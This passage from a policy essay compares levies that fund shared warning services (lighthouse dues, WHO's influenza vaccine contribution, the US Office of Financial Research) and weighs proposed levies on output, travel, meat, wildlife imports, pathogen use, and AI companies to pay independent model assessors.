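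Because the total is fixed, one company's share affects what the others have to pay. If ten equal companies each owed $2.8 million and one refused, the other nine would each have to pay about $311,000 more to keep the total at $28 million. Each company therefore has reason to want the others to pay in full, but also to understate its own use of the network. Light dues are harder to dispute because they depend on a ship's tonnage, which appears on its official certificate.

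WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the organization has collected $350 million. That averages about $23 million a year, or five-sixths of the full $28 million. The shortfall could reflect late or missing payments, but it may just reflect a slow start to collection. With inflation of 2.5 per cent a year, a fixed $28 million would buy about a fifth less after ten years.

The payment is much less binding than light dues. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework Partnership Contribution High-level Implementation Plan III* describes it as a contribution "to be paid" by manufacturers under a section of the Framework. But the Framework is a resolution of governments, not a tax law, and WHO can't seize and sell a manufacturer's equipment to collect the money. A national government could pass a law to make its own companies pay, but companies in other countries would gain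 if their governments didn't do the same.

WHO's main leverage is that companies want virus samples. But if WHO refused to supply a vaccine maker, the company might produce less vaccine or produce it later, leaving people less protected against the next pandemic. Withholding a tsunami warning from a country that hasn't paid raises a similar problem. A company can also sometimes make what it needs from a virus's published genetic sequence, without a physical sample, which further weakens the threat.

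Most companies presumably pay for other reasons as well. They benefit from the network, $28 million is a small sum for a whole industry, and a public dispute with WHO could harm a company whose main customers are governments. So the arrangement is somewhere between a levy and a voluntary contribution. Its steady income is weak evidence that companies would pay much more on the same terms.

Only part of the money goes to surveillance. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* lists laboratories and surveillance among several uses, along with regulation, public communication and pandemic planning. It describes the funds as limited and as a supplement to other money. The scheme has supported 86 countries. Even if WHO had divided all $350 million equally among them, each would have received about $4 million over 15 years, or less than $300,000 a year. That might pay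 for training and some equipment, but it would not cover the cost of running a national laboratory network.

Companies also promise products. WHO has signed more than 100 supply agreements under the Framework and secured access to about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, which would be 550 million doses if manufacturers made 5 billion. Those promises could easily be worth more than the cash, but they improve only the response to a pandemic, not its detection. The new pandemic agreement includes a payment scheme that would apply a similar idea to other diseases.

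### The Office of Financial Research

Before the 2008 financial crisis, each US regulator watched part of the financial system, and no one had a full view of how trouble could spread between banks, investment funds and markets. Congress wanted better warning of the next crisis, so in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it set up the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to collect data, study threats and support the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators.

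The Treasury funds the office through assessments on certain bank holding companies and other financial companies, charged in proportion to their assets. The companies paid $94.2 million in 2025. If their assets totaled $20 trillion, a bank with $1 trillion would have paid about $4.7 million. The companies can hardly refuse to pay, because the government they would owe also regulates them.

Congress doesn't have to approve the office's budget each year. This should protect the office from the kind of dispute that threatens NASA's asteroid telescope, but it hasn't protected the office from the administration. The table shows the figures in the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, in millions of dollars for fiscal years ending in September.

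| Year | Assessments | Spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 94.2 | 100.5 | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 68.6 | 85.5 | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 52.0 | 62.0 | 72 |

Over two years, assessments fall by 45 per cent and the number of staff by 62 per cent. Spending falls between 2026 and 2027 almost entirely because severance and similar payments end after 2026. The office lost more capacity earlier, when staff left.

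The staff figures also fit press reports that seem to describe smaller cuts. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) reported that the office lost half its staff in 2025 and faced a further 30 per cent cut. If a staff of 189 falls by 47 per cent and then by 30 per cent, about 70 people remain. GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, reported that the administration had also tried to close the office in 2025.

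Cutting the office does not reduce the federal deficit, because financial companies pay for it (Government Executive, 2026), and the savings go to them. An employee told the outlet that the administration did not want an early-warning system that would point out risks. That is one person's interpretation, and the Treasury did not reply to the outlet's request for comment. The office describes the changes as a search for efficiency, with the Treasury taking over some support services and artificial intelligence doing some routine work.

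The office had also faced cuts in 2018, during the first Trump administration, when it laid off 40 people as part of a plan to cut its budget by a quarter, to about $76 million, according to Competition Policy International's *US Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog*. Spending later recovered, rising from $70.5 million in 2021 to $119.1 million in 2024, before the latest cuts. The assessed companies could pay throughout, so these swings reflect who ran the Treasury much more than the levy's base.

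A shortage of cash doesn't explain the cuts either. The office expects to have $61 million left at the end of 2027, nearly as much as it plans to spend that year. Some of that balance is deliberate, because the office collects the money for the first half of each year in advance. But if it had needed its former staff, it could have raised the assessments instead of lowering them.

There is little evidence that the office has warned of anything. An opinion article, American Banker's *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, credits the office's researchers with early warnings about the Treasury basis trade. In this trade, hedge funds buy government bonds, largely with borrowed money, and sell futures contracts to profit from the small price difference between the two. If lenders pull back, the funds may have to sell their bonds quickly, which can disrupt a market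 that the whole financial system depends on.

The article says the warnings came long before March 2020, when investors rushed to raise cash as COVID-19 spread. The office may have spotted a real weakness, but the article adds that the office's later research found the trade was not the biggest contributor to that stress. The article defends the office and doesn't describe anyone acting on the warnings, so it is weak evidence that they reduced losses.

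The case for the office's data is stronger. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a company borrows cash for a short time against securities such as government bonds. Regulators could already see about $7 trillion of this lending, and the office's new data collection added more than $5 trillion. These data can lead to a warning only if someone analyses them, and the research and data centres will have a combined 34 staff in 2027, down from 69 in 2025.

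The office's official performance measures cover how often it updates its public monitors and whether it answers the Council's requests on time. It scored 99 and 100 per cent on these in 2025, but an office could score perfectly on both and still miss the next crisis. The office may also give regulators some warnings in private, where outsiders can't judge them.

### Control over the payers and over the money

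The table compares the levies, with light dues converted at $1.30 to the pound.

| | Light dues | Partnership Contribution | Financial research assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly yield | $126 million | $28 million | $94 million in 2025, $52 million expected in 2027 |
| Main threat to the income | Less shipping | Companies that don't pay, and inflation | The administration |
| What payers need | A port | Virus samples | Permission to operate |
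| Penalty for not paying | Seizure or detention | No direct power to seize assets | A debt to the government |

Together they raised about $248 million a year at 2025 rates, an eighth of what the $2 billion system would cost. Governments chose the amounts to cover fairly small services, and ships, drug companies and banks could all have paid more. But with few payers, a larger levy would soon become noticeable. To raise $2 billion from the ships that now pay light dues, the authorities would have to charge about sixteen times as much, and some ships would start using ports elsewhere. The airline charge can be as low as 40 cents because so many people would pay it.

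Light dues have been the most dependable of the three. Their yield varies with trade, but a cash reserve and a rate that ministers review every year have covered the losses. The Partnership Contribution is steady but small, and its fixed total doesn't grow with need. The financial assessments were the least stable, despite their secure base, because the people who set the amount wanted a smaller office.

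No levy is completely independent of its payers. When Coase wrote, a committee representing shipowners, insurers and shippers attended the yearly conference on the lighthouse budget. It had no legal authority, but the lighthouse authorities and the government took its opinions into account. This gave payers some protection against a second light that cost more than it was worth, and also a chance to resist lights that would mainly have helped ships that paid nothing. WHO's dependence on its payers is more awkward because it needs both the companies' money and their vaccines. American banks gain when the Treasury cuts their assessments, but that alone is not evidence that they asked for the cuts.

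The collector's control over something payers need explains fairly well why these levies could raise money, but it explains much less about whether the warning service survives. The US government has great power over banks, yet it halved the staff of its own financial early-warning office in a year. Compulsory payment addresses free riding among payers, but it doesn't stop officials who undervalue the warnings from cutting the service. WHO has little leverage over drug companies and has still collected most of what it asked for. Three levies are too few to prove a general rule, but a service probably has a better chance of lasting if the people who pay for it also want it. Shipowners have an obvious use for a lighthouse, while a bank may see an office that studies its risks as a nuisance.

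Some shared warning systems are also harder to fund with a levy than others. Drug companies need samples from disease laboratories, and ships and hotels need permission to use a coast, so a levy can be a condition of access. People benefit from an asteroid survey without asking for samples or permission. Governments could fund one with a charge on something unrelated, such as air travel, but they would have to collect it at airports in nearly 200 countries. Any government could refuse, keep its flights slightly cheaper and receive the same warnings. If countries with a fifth of the world's passengers stayed out, the charge everywhere else would have to rise from 40 cents to 50.

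## Proposed levies and the choices in designing one

A new levy can charge people whose activities create a danger, people the warnings protect, or people who can afford to pay. Nobody creates the danger of an asteroid or a tsunami, so a levy to fund warnings of either has to use one of the last two options. A levy for pandemic warnings could also charge farming, the wildlife trade or international travel, which all help diseases start or spread.

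A levy on the people who create a danger can reduce that danger as well as raise money, but the more it discourages them, the less it collects. If traders import 100 million wild animals a year, a levy of $30 per animal raises $3 billion, but only $1.5 billion if it halves imports. Fewer outbreaks will then start, but the laboratories that watch for them will cost as much to run as before.

It seems fair to charge those who benefit from pandemic surveillance, which is nearly everyone. Nobody can measure how much each country benefits, but national income or output can stand in for that, as it does in UN dues, and it also reflects ability to pay. Revenue from a levy based only on ability to pay can be unreliable. A Center for Global Development article from the second year of COVID-19 suggested a temporary surcharge on multinational firms whose profits had jumped during the pandemic. Such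 a surcharge would raise money just after a disaster but very little in quiet years, when a warning system still has to pay its staff.

Whoever designs the levy must also decide where to collect it, who controls the money, whether to reserve the money for a stated purpose, and what to do about countries that refuse to join. The table compares the main proposals. The yield of the output levy is based on world output of $120 trillion.

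| What the levy would charge | Rate | Yearly yield | Does the charge itself reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National output | 0.003% | $3.6 billion | No |
| International travel or commerce | None proposed | No estimate | Hardly, if the fee is small |
| Meat and other animal products | A share of a fixed total | $1.35 billion | Hardly, at this rate |
| Imports of wild animals | A share of a fixed total | $3.15 billion | Probably, if importers pay it |
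| Products developed from shared pathogens | Up to 1.5% of revenue | No estimate | No |
| Development of general-purpose AI | 0.05% of capital spending | $10–50 million per company | Only if companies act on the findings |

### A share of national output

In *The World Can Prevent Future Pandemics. Here's How to Fund It*, a 2022 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Thabrany proposed a compulsory yearly contribution from every country, modelled on social health insurance. His example rate was 0.003 per cent of national output. He reasoned that if COVID-19 cut world output by about 3 per cent, a payment a thousandth of that size was easy to justify. His reasoning holds if the contributions lower the yearly chance of another such pandemic by at least 0.1 percentage points.

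The $3.6 billion would more than cover the $2 billion system in the worked example, but only about a third of the $10.5 billion preparedness gap. The United States would owe about $900 million a year, and a country with a $20 billion economy would owe $600,000. Many poor countries would probably get back more than they paid, because Thabrany wants the money distributed solely by public-health need. But the levy gives no country a reason to become safer, because a government that shut its riskiest animal markets would owe as much as before.

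Thabrany would have a council calculate how much money the fund needs, set the rate and distribute the proceeds. He would restrict spending to work on diseases that threaten other countries, including detection, a global warning system, and vaccines and drugs free of intellectual property rights.

Restrictions of this kind can prevent money from being spent where it is needed. A fund reserved for influenza, for instance, couldn't be used against a new coronavirus. The best solution is to reserve money for a task, such as detecting dangerous outbreaks, without naming the disease. Thabrany's list does this. A council that can change the rate could also stop the fund from accumulating money it doesn't need.

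His outline is weaker on enforcement, because it lists no penalty for countries that don't pay. Without one, the levy is much like the assessed contributions that governments already pay late. The Center for Global Development article also called for "fair share" payments, based on the size of each country's economy and population. It noted that many richer countries had not paid the fair shares already proposed for the international programme that supplied COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines, even in the middle of the pandemic.

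### Fees on travel and commerce

The same article proposed small national fees on international travel, transactions or commerce, on the grounds that these activities spread diseases quickly. It did not specify a rate or estimate how much the fees would raise. A fee of 40 cents per air passenger, calculated earlier as enough to fund a $2 billion system, would be too small to deter much travel, so it would do little to slow the spread of a virus.

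One of its models was the airline levy that supports Unitaid, an international body that works to bring poorer countries treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. France began charging the levy in 2006, at rates from €1 for a short economy flight to €40 for a long one in business or first class. The French levy raised roughly €150 million to €200 million a year in its first decade. About ten countries adopted a version, including Chile, South Korea and several in Africa, but most of the largest aviation markets did not. Britain and Brazil, which helped found Unitaid, paid from their ordinary budgets instead.

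One country can evidently charge its passengers for a global cause without waiting for others to join. But France, which has a large aviation market, raised only about a tenth of what the $2 billion system would need. Unitaid's record is good evidence that airlines can collect a fee like this, but it also suggests that few governments will ask them to.

Participating countries could reduce the revenue lost when others refuse to join by charging arriving passengers who had not paid on departure. Suppose the countries outside the scheme account for a fifth of international traffic, and journeys are spread evenly between countries. Only 4 per cent of international journeys would then be between two outside countries and go uncharged. To make up the loss, members would have to raise a 40-cent fee to about 42 cents, compared with 50 cents if they charged only departures. Domestic flights in the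 outside countries would still go uncharged.

Businesses often warn that a tax will drive activity to places that don't charge it. This is a serious worry for some levies, and the objection becomes stronger as the fee rises. Hardly anyone would change planes in another country to save 40 cents, but a few people might do so to save €40.

A more awkward problem is that the levy may crowd out other funding. The Center for Global Development article conceded that money is "fungible", meaning that earmarking one source of income doesn't stop a treasury from moving other money elsewhere. The Pandemic Fund's grants come to about $460 million a year. Even if governments ended all of them when a $2 billion levy began, spending would still rise by about $1.5 billion. But governments could also cut other health aid, and a rule requiring them to maintain existing spending would be hard to enforce, since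 nobody knows what they would have spent without the levy.

Legislatures can also redirect revenue from the levy itself. The article's other model was the September 11 Security Fee, which American air passengers pay towards airport security. Starting in 2014, Congress used part of that revenue to reduce the federal deficit. Sending the money straight to an international fund would make this harder, but legislators may be less willing to approve a tax whose proceeds they can't control.

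Abolishing a tax break might be easier than creating a tax. The Center for Global Development article estimated that ending duty-free sales would raise about $7 billion a year. It suggested starting with tobacco, noting that governments had agreed to end duty-free tobacco sales in the global tobacco treaty but had not done so. People would smoke less, which would make them less vulnerable to some infections. However, the revenue would be split among national treasuries, and each government would still have to choose to spend its share on early-warning systems.

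### A tax on meat and wild animals

A proposal from early in the COVID-19 pandemic would charge countries for activities that allow animal diseases to infect people. Governments would together pay $4.5 billion a year for disease surveillance and response. They would divide 30 per cent of this according to how much meat and other animal produce each country consumed, and 70 per cent according to how many wild animals it imported. These percentages are based on an estimate that farming causes about 30 per cent of transmission risk and the wild animal trade about 70 per cent.

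Each government could raise its share however it liked, for example by taxing animal products or the profits of industrial farms and wildlife importers. The charge would change what people buy only if the government passed it on, because paying from general taxation would leave the prices of meat and exotic pets unchanged.

Even if governments passed the whole $1.35 billion cost on to consumers, they would barely discourage meat-eating. The world produces roughly 350 million tonnes of meat a year, so the charge would add about 0.4 cents to the price of a kilogram, or about 15 cents a year for someone who eats 40 kilograms. Spreading the cost over milk and eggs as well would make the charge smaller.

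At that level, the objection that a meat tax hurts poor consumers is not very persuasive. It would be more persuasive against a tax large enough to change diets. At $1 a kilogram, the same person would pay $40 a year, a heavy burden for a family living on a few dollars a day. But at current consumption, that tax would raise about $350 billion, nearly eighty times what the surveillance system needs. Governments could return almost all of it in equal payments to every resident, so that people who ate less meat than average received more than they paid. Such a tax would be a much bigger political project than a warning system, so there is little reason to delay the warning system until it passes.

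The charge on wild animals has a better chance of reducing the danger. If countries imported 100 million animals a year, raising $3.15 billion would require a charge of $31.50 per animal, enough to make many cheap animals unprofitable. But the charge covers only imports, so a country would owe nothing for bats its hunters sell in local markets, even though a new disease could start there. Some traders would also turn to smuggling, which would keep inspectors from testing their animals. The proposal calls for comparing importers' records with exporters' and funding better monitoring of wild animals. Comparing records would catch some misreporting, but not animals that both sides leave out.

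The fixed total also weakens the incentive to cut imports. A country that halves its imports alone will owe much less, but if every country does so, each will owe the same as before. The organisers expect to need less money as the risk falls, so bills should eventually shrink, but an individual government has little control over that.

The most original part of the proposal is how it treats countries that do not pay. The World Trade Organization (WTO) would let other members impose tariffs on a defaulter, up to its share of the estimated $60 billion average yearly cost of epidemics. A country responsible for 2 per cent of the risk would normally owe $90 million, but could face up to $1.2 billion in tariffs if it refused to pay. The countries that imposed the tariffs would pass $90 million to the surveillance system and keep the rest.

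Most penalties have a free-riding problem because each country would prefer someone else to do the punishing. Letting enforcers keep the surplus deals with this, but it also gives countries a reason to look for defaulters among their commercial rivals. Tariffs raise prices for the enforcing country's own consumers, and the defaulter may retaliate. WTO members would first have to agree to give the organisation this new power. They have not even agreed on judges for its appeals body, which has had too few to hear cases since 2019.

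### Payments in return for pathogens

WHO's member states are negotiating a charge on companies that profit from shared samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. The charge is the successor to the influenza Partnership Contribution and is part of the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and they cannot open the agreement for signature until they finish the annex. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text, though the Brazilian co-chair said there had been significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. Three more rounds are due between January and March 2027. The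 target is the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

In March 2026 the IGWG Bureau, the officials who steer the talks, circulated its *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026). Manufacturers that signed a contract with WHO would make annual payments, but the draft leaves the rate blank. In a pandemic emergency, they would aim to provide WHO with 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. They would also choose at least two other commitments from a list, such as training or licensing their products to manufacturers in developing countries. The draft reserves none of the money for surveillance, so even a high rate might do little for early warning.

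Two groups of developing countries, the African Group and the Group for Equity, have jointly proposed that commercial users pay up to 1.5 per cent of their gross revenue from each product or service that relies on the shared material. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), which supports the proposals, describes the two groups as representing over 80 countries and about three-quarters of the world's people.

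Every $10 billion of covered sales would bring in at most $150 million, so raising $2 billion a year would take at least $133 billion of sales. Companies might sell that much during a pandemic, but products for diseases that have not yet spread widely usually have few buyers. Like the surcharge on pandemic profits, this levy would tend to raise the most money when it was already too late for an early warning. A fixed yearly fee or a large reserve would suit a surveillance network better.

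Drug companies object to compulsory payments, however low the rate. IFPMA's *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026), from the industry's international federation, argues that very few vaccines and treatments for emerging diseases are in development, and that mandatory contributions would divert scarce money and drive companies away. The concern is reasonable, since a company that keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit would lose 7.5 per cent of that profit to a 1.5 per cent charge on revenue. But it would owe the charge only on products that earned money, so failed research would cost it no more than it does now. Governments could also spend some of the proceeds on early research, which would help small developers most.

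The European Union's model for sharing pathogens includes legally binding contracts, as Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. But the EU opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want, Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. The dispute is about who must sign a contract, and when. The EU and other industrialised countries do not want the full obligations to apply to every user from the earliest stages of research. They argue that this would slow science, burden small companies and encourage users to get pathogens elsewhere. An EU text published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, would only encourage universities and other non-profit bodies to contribute. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* lists Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, Norway, Switzerland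 and South Korea in the same negotiating bloc as the EU.

Developing countries fear that they would have to hand over samples at once and then rely on goodwill for vaccines. Under the African Group's model, countries or regions would keep control of their samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. There is some recent, though weak, evidence to support their distrust of voluntary payments. The Cali Fund, which invites companies to pay for using genetic data from nature, was still empty in September 2025, according to Munoz Tellez (2025) in *Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, but it had opened only that February.

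The payments also affect warnings by changing what a country gains from sharing. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that countries could not accept a duty to share pathogens while richer ones refused access contracts and early benefits. In the meningitis study, reporting rose after WHO offered subsidised vaccine. A promise of vaccines in an early outbreak might also encourage reporting, but a promise that applies only in a full pandemic would reward a country long after it had to decide whether to report.

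As with influenza, published genetic sequences weaken WHO's power to make companies pay. Pakistan responded that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (quoted in Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That argument may persuade a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is less likely to persuade one that already has the sequence and wants to avoid paying.

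Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, suggests imposing the obligations when a company registers or sells a pandemic product. Governments could do this because they decide which medicines companies may sell, and they would not have to prove which sample a company had used. Love, who works for an organisation that campaigns for access to medicines, shares the industry's worry that conditions on data will obstruct scientists. Under his proposal, scientists could exchange data freely, and charges would apply only when somebody had a product to sell.

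This seems the better place to collect, for the same reason that light dues work at ports. But the United States has left WHO, so a company could sell there without paying unless the US government chose to take part. Regulators also could not sensibly block a vaccine in an emergency over an unpaid bill, though they could let the company sell it and recover the money afterwards.

The South Centre brief also proposes that countries' duty to share pathogens should begin only after a minimum number of manufacturers have joined. This is close to an assurance contract, since no country would be bound to share until enough companies had joined. The brief criticises the March draft for omitting this minimum, without which the scheme could formally start on time with hardly any companies in it. It also criticises the draft for not requiring all parts of the scheme to start together, but the draft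 does require this.

### A common fund for testing AI

Control of the money matters most when the warning may be about the people who pay. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) discuss this problem for organisations that test advanced AI models for serious dangers. Many of these organisations are small, and one that relies on an AI company for its income has a reason to assess that company's models leniently. They compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Philanthropy has paid for some AI assessments, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and small to support the whole field.

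One proposal would have the leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would manage the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first companies together and provide the initial money. Assessors would have to meet set standards and would move to a different company after a fixed period.

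Pooling the money reduces a company's power over any one assessor. A company that hires an assessor directly can end the contract after a critical report. If five companies each pay $30 million into a shared fund, a company that resents a report can still withdraw its money, but this would cut the whole fund by a fifth and would not single out the assessor that wrote the report. The fund's managers would then face the threat of withdrawal, and they might quietly avoid assessors known to be harsh. Fixed rates and published reasons for choosing each assessor would help, but a company that can leave whenever it likes still has considerable influence.

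Koivula and Tlaie suggest a contribution of 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on yearly capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and note that large American companies pay broadly similar amounts for financial audits. The estimate is right only if nearly all of that spending is on AI, and companies also build data centres for other purposes. The formula would also miss some developers, because a company that rents its computers from a cloud provider may train a very powerful model with little capital spending of its own.

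The proposal does not include a law to make companies pay, so contributions to the fund would be voluntary, with a suggested rate, and each company could hope that its rivals would cover the cost. The existing AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially managed on the industry's behalf, is a precedent for pooling company and philanthropic money under an outside manager, but it is not evidence that companies will keep paying an assessor whose findings could delay a product.

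In the longer run, Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that accept independent assessment, backed by clear liability for harm. This could make paying into the fund worthwhile for each company, as could the shared liability scheme described earlier. They admit that insurers will struggle to price a risk that could affect the whole world at once. More directly, regulators could require an assessment before a company releases a model and accept only assessors chosen by the fund. The EU's code of practice for these models already sets out when companies need an independent assessment. If a company could not meet such a requirement without paying into the fund, the contribution would work much like a levy, and a company that left the fund would have to give up the European market.
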